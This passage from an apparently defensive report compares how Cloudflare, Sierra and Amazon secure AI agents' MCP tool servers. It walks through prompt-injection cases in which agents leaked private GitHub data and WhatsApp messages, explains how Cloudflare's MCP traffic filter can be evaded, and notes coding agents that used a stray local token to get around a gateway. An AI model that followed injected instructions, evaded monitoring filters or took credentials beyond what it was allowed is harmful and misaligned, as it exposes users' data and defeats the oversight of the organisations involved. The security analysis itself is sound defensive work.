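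Each test ran only once, using models that are no longer the newest. The gateways were left on their default settings, so any optional security filters may have been off. The results therefore do not show how well a carefully configured product would work. Companies can now buy these proxies more easily, but there is still no evidence that they reliably catch injected instructions, so the NSA's caution still seems right for regulated data.

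### Comparison with Errico and colleagues

Errico and colleagues published their framework six months before the NSA's guidance. It has five groups of controls: individual logins and permissions, records of what each agent did, sandboxes, checks on the content of calls, and central approval of servers. The two documents agree on much of this, but the main difference is that Errico and colleagues would apply all five through a gateway, while the NSA relies more on ordinary network boundaries.

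A gateway is better placed to catch the payroll attack, because it can log the agent's calls to both servers and block the second call. But Errico and colleagues acknowledge that its operators must decide what happens when it malfunctions. It can pass calls unchecked, which keeps agents working without its protection, or refuse all calls, which stops their work. Even if calls went through unchecked, the example company's firewall would still keep the exchange-rate server away from the payroll database.

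Neither document tests its recommendations. Errico and colleagues aim for a gateway delay too small for users to notice, but they do not measure it.

The NSA's advice about where servers should run is probably compatible with that of Errico and colleagues. Errico and colleagues would ban servers on employees' own machines, apart from explicitly approved ones, and run the rest in containers that the company manages. The NSA prefers a "local instance" for private data, but it also recommends registering locally deployed servers and making them available for internal use, so "local" probably means on the organisation's own infrastructure and not necessarily on a laptop. A payroll server in the company's own data centre would then satisfy both recommendations.

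## Cloudflare: centrally hosted servers and a search for unregistered ones

Cloudflare runs a worldwide network and sells security services on it. For its own staff, a central team hosts the tool servers rather than letting employees run them on laptops. Employees reach the servers through one portal, and the company filters its internet traffic to look for servers that nobody approved. Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026) described this arrangement in April.

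The deployment is small compared with Uber's or Snap's. *WriteGuard* (Roe-Meschke and Johnson) reports that the portal connected 13 servers in April and 27 by August. The company's internal AI tools as a whole had about 3,700 users in April (Cloudflare, 2026).

Cloudflare also sells the products it used. Cloudflare's *The AI engineering stack we built internally* names one for each layer of the system. InfoQ (2026) restated the April account without testing it. Enkrypt AI's *Cloudflare Just Defined Enterprise MCP Architecture* (2026) praised the design but argued that it lacks a security layer, and Enkrypt AI is itself a security vendor. No independent team seems to have tested the deployment, although researchers have studied Code Mode, one of its main techniques.

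### Why Cloudflare moved away from local servers

With local servers, each employee chose which software to install, where to get it and when to update it. Cloudflare's security staff could not manage any of this, and the company warns that software from unvetted sources increases the risk of an attack. A central team can check the source of a hosted server, update it once for everyone and see who uses it. If a server turned out to be malicious, as `postmark-mcp` did, the team could shut down one hosted copy instead of searching hundreds of laptops.

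However, a remote server cannot open a project folder on a laptop, so some tools have no remote equivalent. The policy also leaves some software running locally. Cloudflare's product documentation, *MCP server portals*, recommends that many clients connect through a helper program started with `npx mcp-remote@latest`. That command requests the newest version, so an organisation copying Cloudflare's design should pin a reviewed version.

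### Starting a new server from a template

An employee who wants to connect an internal system to agents first needs approval from Cloudflare's AI governance team. The employee then copies a template from the company's shared code repository, writes the tool definitions and deploys the server. The template supplies four protections:

- Employees log in through Cloudflare Access, which can check their identity, location and device.
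- The server records calls in an audit log.
- A separate store holds passwords and keys, so developers do not put them in the code.
- The server blocks write operations until someone enables them.

Cloudflare says the setup takes minutes, presumably not counting the wait for approval. The governance team can probably keep up with reviews because the portal gained only 14 servers in about four months. If each review took four hours, the team would spend about 14 hours a month on them. Cloudflare does not explain what the team checks or whether it reviews a server again when a developer adds a tool.

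All the servers began as read-only. When staff asked for tools that could change things, Cloudflare built WriteGuard, a shared layer that checks each call before the tool's code runs. The server's developers assign every tool to a risk tier:

| Tier | Example | What WriteGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Viewing a proposed code change | Lets the call through unchanged |
| Minimal impact | Marking a notification as read | Depends on the tool's settings |
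| Contained write | Commenting on a code change | Adds a label naming the agent, and logs the call |
| Critical | Merging a code change, which usually triggers a release | Blocks and logs the call if the tool is disabled, as this one is |

Employees cannot switch off WriteGuard, although they could switch off a prompt in their own client. WriteGuard depends on the developer choosing the right tier. A tool that sends email would pass unchecked if the developer labelled it read-only.

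Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer whose agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon under the engineer's own name. WriteGuard's labels and logs would make it much easier to find the agent responsible and repair the damage. They might not stop it, because updating a ticket is a contained write and the tiers classify tools regardless of how often they are called. A limit on calls per hour would help, and Gerstenhaber and Johnson list rate limits among the checks a server can make.

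### What each employee can see

An employee connects to the portal once and finds every internal and outside server they are allowed to use. Administrators can hide individual tools. In Cloudflare's example, finance staff get a portal with only the read-only tools from the code repository's server, while engineers on company laptops get one whose tools can also change code. The example illustrates what the product can do, but in August Cloudflare's own staff were using a single portal.

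The product's default settings are looser than Cloudflare's template. When an administrator adds a server, the portal makes all of that server's tools available. For many servers, it also fetches the tool list about every two hours and automatically enables any new tools. A vendor could add a tool that deletes records, and employees' agents could call it the same day. Administrators can set `default_disabled` to true so that new tools start disabled, as they do at Uber.

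Each portal holds up to 80 servers, so an organisation with 500 would need at least seven. By October the portals could also reach servers on private networks.

### Looking for unregistered servers in web traffic

An employee can still connect an agent directly to an outside server by adding one line to a settings file. Cloudflare's web filter looks for three signs of this:

- **Hostname:** a known server such as `mcp.stripe.com`, or another address beginning with `mcp.`
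- **Web address:** a path such as `/mcp` or `/mcp/sse`
- **Message content:** the names of the protocol's operations

The first two signs miss a server at an ordinary address. For example, an agent might send this message to `https://tools.example.com/api`:

```json
{"jsonrpc":"2.0","id":7,"method":"tools/call","params":{"name":"find_invoices","arguments":{"status":"overdue"}}}
```

Cloudflare's *Detect MCP traffic in Gateway logs*, a tutorial for customers, gives this pattern for finding tool calls:

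```
"method"\s{0,5}:\s{0,5}"tools/call"
```

The filter looks for `"method"`, a colon and then `"tools/call"`, with up to five spaces or line breaks on each side of the colon. The message has no spaces there, so characters 25 to 45 match. The filter can then block, redirect or log the message.

This catches ordinary clients but is easy to evade. The scanner reads only the first 1,024 bytes of a message, and JSON, the message format, lets a sender put long arguments before the method. JSON also allows `tools/call` to be written as `tools\/call`, which the pattern does not match. PHP's standard function for writing JSON does this by default. The tutorial's sample code also needs correcting before use. It defines the set of patterns but never sends it to Cloudflare, and it adds a checksum test meant for card numbers.

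In August Cloudflare added a better test, which looks for the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. The current protocol requires this header on every message a client posts, so the test works regardless of the address or the order of the fields. Older clients may leave the header out of their first message, and the earliest versions of the protocol did not have it.

The filter can also block MCP traffic that does not come through the portal. An employee who connects directly to a server, even an approved one, avoids the portal's tool restrictions and logs. The server itself should also refuse direct connections, because the filter does not cover every device.

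Three kinds of use escape the search completely:

- **Local servers.** Cloudflare's search cannot find the servers its policy is meant to eliminate, because their messages never leave the laptop. Software on the laptop can look for them in clients' settings files, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that its own detector missed servers listed in a project's folder.
- **Traffic the filter cannot decrypt.** In a test for *When Agents Look Like Beacons*, sensors without decryption recorded only addresses, timing and connection details. With decryption, they could read the operation and its arguments.
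- **Devices outside the company's network path.** An employee's personal laptop sends nothing through the filter unless the company manages it.

Cloudflare has not published how many unregistered servers it found, or how many it later discovered by other means.

### Code Mode

Four of Cloudflare's internal servers had 52 tools between them, and the tool definitions used about 9,400 tokens of the model's context. Code Mode replaces them with two definitions that use about 600 tokens, a reduction of 94%. If all 27 servers used as many tokens on average as these four, their definitions would take up about 63,000 tokens without Code Mode and about 600 with it.

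The first tool, `portal_codemode_search`, lets the model write a short program to search the full list for the tools it needs. The second, `portal_codemode_execute`, runs a program that calls those tools. In Cloudflare's example, one program finds a ticket, fetches a document from Google Drive and adds the document's text to the ticket. The program runs in a sandbox, and the passwords stay outside the model's context.

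The 94% covers only the definitions, not the search results that also enter the context or the programs the model has to write. But when Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues tested the general technique on ten servers, it significantly reduced both total tokens and running time (*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, 2026).

### Where permission checks have to move

An employee's client might show an approval prompt before it updates a ticket without Code Mode. With Code Mode, the client receives only a request to run `portal_codemode_execute`, whether the program reads one ticket or changes a thousand. An employee who chooses "always allow" has approved every tool the portal offers them. They could instead read each program before approving it, but the programs are in JavaScript, which a finance clerk, for example, is unlikely to know.

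Checks still work if they come after the program has started making calls:

| Place of the check | What it can examine |
|---|---|
| Client | One request, with the program's text |
| Network filter between client and portal | The same request, if it can decrypt the traffic |
| Between the sandbox and the tool servers | Each tool call and its arguments |
| Tool server | Each call, and the user's identity if the server requires a login |

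Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns developers that code execution "does not replace authorization" and tells them to check permissions in the tool or in the function that carries requests out of the sandbox. WriteGuard follows this advice, so a program that tries to merge code should fail just as a direct call would. Hiding a tool in the portal should also keep programs from calling it, but an organisation should test this before relying on it.

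The portal's logs may be less useful. Cloudflare's *MCP Portal Logs* lists fields for the user, server, tool name and whether the call succeeded, but none for the arguments or the program. The documentation does not make clear whether a program that makes 1,000 calls produces 1,000 log entries or one. WriteGuard avoids the problem for Cloudflare's own servers by recording writes at the server.

By default, any client can turn on Code Mode by adding a few characters to the portal's address. An administrator who relies on approvals in the client therefore has to disable Code Mode for the whole portal.

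Code Mode also gives attackers new methods. Felendler and colleagues identified 16 kinds of attack on this technique, including one that uses error messages. When a program fails, the model reads the error and writes a new version, so a malicious server can return an error containing instructions that the model may turn into code. The sandbox would not stop that code from using tools the employee is allowed to use. The researchers recommend checking the program before it runs and its results afterwards, in addition to using a sandbox.

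An experimental Cloudflare toolkit restores approval for individual calls. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* explains that the program stops when it reaches a call that needs approval, and the application can show a person the exact action and arguments. If the person approves, the program restarts from the beginning but reuses the recorded results of earlier calls, so it does not, for instance, send the same email twice.

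If the person refuses, the program ends, but its earlier calls remain in effect. The toolkit can try to reverse a call only if a developer has written a way to undo that action. By default, it deletes older records once it holds records of about 50 finished programs, so an organisation that wants a longer audit trail has to raise the limit or copy the records elsewhere.

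## Sierra and Amazon: watching which data and tools are combined

When a Code Mode program copies a document into a ticket, Cloudflare can check the read and the write separately and allow both, but neither check covers whether the document belongs in that ticket. Amazon looks for dangerous combinations before an agent runs, by scanning the list of servers it will use. Sierra, a company that builds AI agents for other businesses, looks for them while the agent is running, by tracking whose data each session has read.

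### Safe tools in an unsafe sequence

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how Invariant Labs, a security company, made an agent leak private data through GitHub's official server. The user had one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository, so the attacker filed a report containing instructions for AI agents. When the user asked the agent to look at the open reports, it followed those instructions, read the private repositories and published what it found, including the user's salary, in the public one. Every tool worked as its developer intended, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server.

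GitHub later added a partial defence. According to GitHub (2025), its remote server now checks what agents send to public repositories and blocks calls that contain an exposed secret unless the user chooses to proceed. This protects passwords and keys, but not other private data such as salaries.

In the WhatsApp demonstration in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the agent never had to call the malicious server, and the stolen messages were sent out as an ordinary WhatsApp message. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have stopped this attack, because the server's tool description alone misled the agent. In a second experiment, a single incoming message made the agent leak the user's contacts without any malicious server, although this attack was harder to get working.

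Zha and colleagues tested whether the danger comes from combining tools. They took 19 confirmed attacks that used several tools on one server and tried to get the same effect with the last tool alone. None of the attempts worked. In one of the original attacks, a browser server's tools opened a web page, clicked a button and uploaded a file from the user's machine to the attacker. The vendor first said the problem was outside its security scope, then changed how the server handled uploads about two weeks later.

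### Three labels instead of thousands of combinations

The tool labels in the MCP project's March post cover three conditions that Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", had already warned about in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He wrote that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. One tool can meet more than one condition. An email account meets all three, because it holds private messages, accepts text from strangers and can send mail. An agent can also send data out without an upload tool, by loading a web image whose address contains the stolen text.

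Checking every combination by hand quickly becomes impossible. Among *n* services there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Sierra's gateway, which one or two engineers began building in spring 2026, shows how fast these numbers grow. The service and user figures come from an engineer's account, *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary*:

| Time | Services | Weekly users | Pairs | Triples |
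|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 1 | 1 person | 0 | 0 |
| Week 4 | 12 | 54% of staff | 66 | 220 |
| Week 8 | 24 | 84% | 276 | 2,024 |
| Week 13 | 40 | 86% | 780 | 9,880 |
| Publication | 45 | 89% | 990 | 14,190 |

At ten minutes each, 14,190 triples would take 2,365 hours, or about 15 months of one person's work. Adding a 46th service would create another 45 pairs and 990 triples.

Labelling each service by Willison's conditions takes 45 × 3 = 135 yes-or-no answers, and a new service adds three more. Software can then check any group of services by looking for at least one "yes" in each column:

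| Server | Reads private data | Reads outsiders' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Yes | No | No |
| Public holidays | No | No | No |
| Web reader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Email | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An agent with the payroll and holiday servers meets only the first condition. If it has payroll and the web reader instead, it meets all three, although neither server does so alone. The email server is dangerous even without another server.

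In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) labelled 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers in nearly the same way. They found 128 servers that could fetch outsiders' text, 155 that could read private data and 96 that could send data out. Only two could do all three, so a reviewer checking servers one at a time would have found only those. Choosing one server from each group gives about 1.9 million combinations that together could do all three. The counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers required accounts that the team had trouble getting.

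The team built ten attacks from popular tools and tried each one ten times. Nine worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. When they tried one attack on several models, it failed every time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but usually succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All of these models date from 2025. A company that lets employees choose their own models can't rely on the most resistant one to stop attacks, but the labels apply whichever model an employee uses.

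A language model proposed the labels from the tool descriptions, and reviewers then checked them. The model found 98% of the capabilities the reviewers confirmed, and 85.5% of the labels it proposed were correct. The reviewers saw the model's reasoning, which may have made them too ready to agree. Checking took 71 hours, or about three minutes per server. At that rate, 45 services would take less than two and a half hours.

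### Amazon's scan of agent configurations

James Hood, a principal engineer at AWS, described Amazon's approach in a ten-minute talk in April 2026. According to the programme of MCP Dev Summit North America (2026), the company has made hundreds of tool servers available to its tens of thousands of engineers. Teams bundle servers and skills into agent configurations that other teams can install.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Amazon's internal registry labels servers by Willison's three conditions, and Amazon scans configurations for dangerous combinations. For example, if someone adds a web reader to a popular payroll configuration, the scan can detect the dangerous combination before thousands of engineers install the new version. Labelling 300 servers requires 900 answers, three per server, instead of a check on each of the roughly 4.5 million possible groups of three servers.

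The Foundation's summary does not explain who assigns the labels, how often they are renewed or whether a dangerous configuration is blocked or only flagged. If an engineer can add a web reader after installing an approved payroll configuration, a scan at installation will miss the combination.

A more basic difficulty is that most useful agents seem to meet all three conditions. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents, and 98 of them met all three. In eight of the ten classes of agent, every agent did, according to Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar*. If Amazon's agents were similar, a scan that blocked every such configuration would block nearly all of them.

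Amazon's own figure may be lower because the report covers products that vendors design for many customers, whereas an internal agent may do one job with a few tools. Help Net Security notes that the same product can get very different scores depending on its configuration. The report's publisher sells AI security services, so it has an interest in the subject. Adversa AI's *The AI risk quadrant for agents* describes the numbers as a reading at one point in time.

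The labels are more useful for finding a condition an agent can do without. An agent that sorts public bug reports doesn't need private repositories, and one that answers questions about payroll can usually work without the web. Labelling individual tools rather than whole servers helps further. An agent that has only the email server's reading tool can't send anything through that server. In Zhao and colleagues' census, 27.2% of servers had at least one of the three capabilities, but only 8.7% of tools did.

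### Sierra's tags for customers and sensitivity

Sierra's engineers help build agents for many customers and need access to those customers' data. Sierra worried that a coding agent might read one customer's internal procedures and reuse them for another to save time. The intersection rule would not prevent this, because the engineer and the agent may each have permission to read both customers' procedures. Sierra's production systems keep customers' data separate, but Slack channels and internal documents often don't indicate whose information they contain.

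In the third week of the project, when the gateway had six services, Sierra added a system that examines what each tool returns. It works in three stages:

1. Ordinary software, without a language model, lists the customers that the text might concern.
2. A fast model narrows the list.
3. A slower model decides which customer, if any, the data is about and how sensitive it is.

The first two stages reduce the number of customers the slower model has to consider. The gateway then blocks attempts to read sensitive data about more than one customer in the same session. Sierra approved the gateway for the whole company only after this system was in place.

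Suppose an engineer asks an agent to improve an airline's refund process, and Sierra also works for a bank. The session might go like this:

| What the agent requests | Tag | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's refund procedure | Airline, sensitive | Allows it and links the session to the airline |
| A list of public holidays | No customer | Allows it |
| A Slack thread about the airline that mentions the bank once | Airline, sensitive | Allows it, because the models ruled out the bank |
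| The bank's refund procedure | Bank, sensitive | Blocks it |

The agent can finish the work using the airline's material. If the engineer has a good reason to compare the two procedures, they can approve the access themselves. The tags describe what a tool returned, so the tool has already run by the time the gateway decides. The gateway can still keep the bank's procedure from the agent, but it couldn't undo any change the tool had made.

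Invariant Labs suggested a similar rule for GitHub, limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would have stopped the GitHub demonstration when the agent tried to access a private repository. It would also block ordinary tasks that involve two repositories, such as updating a program and the library it depends on.

Sierra's rule stops data about different customers from being combined, but it doesn't control where one customer's data goes. If the agent read a web page with hidden instructions to email the airline's procedure to a stranger, the session would still involve only one customer, so another control would have to stop the email.

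### Wrong tags and user overrides

Sierra acknowledges that the system sometimes blocks legitimate work, but it doesn't publish an error rate. Even a low rate could be a nuisance in a long session. If 1% of results got a wrong customer tag, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a session with 40 results would be:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance would be about 4%. Not every wrong tag would cause a block, since the text might not be sensitive.

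Users can override a block, but only through a deliberate action outside the agent's session, and Sierra logs each override. The agent therefore can't approve its own request, and users aren't offered an "always allow" option in the conversation. However, the person who approves is the one who wants the data, so this protects well against an agent's mistake but only weakly against a careless or dishonest employee. People who investigate incidents across many customers may also start approving out of habit.

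The audit log records the calls a session made and which customers' data it read. If a customer asked who had read its procedures, Sierra could search the log by customer instead of working it out from thousands of tool calls.

When a scheduled job needs customer data, Sierra requires it to declare in advance which customers' data and which tools it may use. This resembles Amazon's check of configurations, but it also limits whose data the job can read.

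The tags cover only data that passes through the gateway. Sierra found GitHub's tool server awkward because it had hundreds of tools and returned very long responses. It instead gave its internal agent, Pinecone, a read-only token for specific repositories and let it use GitHub's command-line program. Sierra also chose the command-line program for AWS. Unless Pinecone tags these results in some other way, a session could read one customer's code through GitHub and another customer's documents through the gateway without triggering a block.

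An agent may also bypass the gateway without anyone intending it to. During development, when a login was broken, coding agents found a working token in a local database and used that instead. A company that relies on a gateway should therefore keep other credentials for the same services away from its agents.

### Summaries in place of raw data

Sierra can avoid some of these problems by giving the agent less to read. In week 13, someone asked for a tool to study how customers use "journeys", the workflows that their agents follow. The obvious design would have let any agent read every customer's journeys in full. Sierra built `get_customer_journey_summary` instead:

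1. The agent asks a question about one customer's journey.
2. A separate model, which has no other job, rewrites the question in its own words so that it doesn't ask for sensitive details.
3. The gateway gets an answer to the new question from the journey and returns only that summary.

The agent can compare common patterns across customers without seeing the original text. Even an agent influenced by an attacker can't leak a passage it never received. But the summary may still contain a sensitive fact, and an agent could learn a lot by asking a series of harmless-looking questions.

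*SPA* (2026), a research system, uses a similar separation with a stricter rule. A model without any tools reads the untrusted data, and its answer keeps the security labels of everything it read, so rewriting a confidential or untrusted document doesn't make it safe to send out or act on. If Sierra followed this rule, it would tag each summary with the customer's name and the sensitivity of the original. Most comparisons would then need an override, which would defeat much of the tool's purpose. Sierra therefore has to rely on the summaries to omit sensitive details.

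### Checking before use or during use

Amazon's check takes little work because its staff or software label each server once, then relabel it when its tools change. Sierra may have to run two models on each tool result, which would add cost and delay, though it doesn't report how much.

| | Scan of the configuration | Tags on the data |
|---|---|---|
| When the work occurs | When a server or configuration changes | Whenever a tool returns data |
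| Typical false alarm | An agent that could combine the three conditions but never does | A result tagged with the wrong customer |
| Typical miss | A wrong label, or a server added later | Reworded data, or data from outside the gateway |
| How an attacker could interfere | A misleading tool description, if a model assigns the labels | Any text that the tagging models read |

No published study has tested either company's system, but researchers have measured similar methods.

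Software could check pairs of tools directly, without labels. Zha and colleagues paid about $0.0004 each time a model judged whether one tool could feed another on the same server. If Sierra's 45 services had ten tools each, checking all 202,000 or so ordered pairs would cost roughly $83 at that price. Dealing with the results would be harder. About 21% of the judgements in Zha and colleagues' sample found a possible link, and at that rate Sierra would have some 43,000 linked pairs to consider. (Tools on different servers may be linked less often, and the software does not yet analyse sequences that cross servers.) People can check three labels per server, though the labels are much cruder.

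*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) offers the most relevant measurements of tracking during use. It tested a system called NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios. NeuroTaint missed 13 cases in which data influenced a later action and raised 16 false alarms, compared with 106 for an earlier system, FIDES. Tracking is hard because a model can reword what it reads, or let it affect a decision without repeating any of it. Of NeuroTaint's 16 false alarms, 14 came from 14 scenarios in which several sources covered overlapping topics, and it got all of those scenarios wrong. This could be a problem for a company like Sierra, whose customers may have very similar refund procedures.

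An attacker can also try again after a failure. Willison calls a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failing one. If 20 attempts each had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. An attacker may also have written the text that a tagging model reads, and could try to mislead the model into tagging a document as concerning no customer.

Several systems from 2026 limit the damage such a mistake can do. *SafeFlow* (2026) lets a model point to evidence about what a piece of text contains but not authorise its release. *APPA* (2026) marks results without a label as "Unknown" instead of assuming they are safe. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps a customer's label on data even when the model seems not to have used it. Sierra could borrow from all three by letting its models add restrictions freely but allowing only ordinary software or a person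 to remove them. This would cause more false alarms. In the airline session, for example, the models could no longer dismiss the passing mention of the bank.

A company can also use both kinds of check. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that examines a chain of tools before use and then tracks what the session reads. In one example, an agent has both a database and a cloud upload tool. It may query the database, but once it has read confidential data, the system refuses any upload for the rest of the session. An agent whose tools could meet all three of Willison's conditions can therefore still run.
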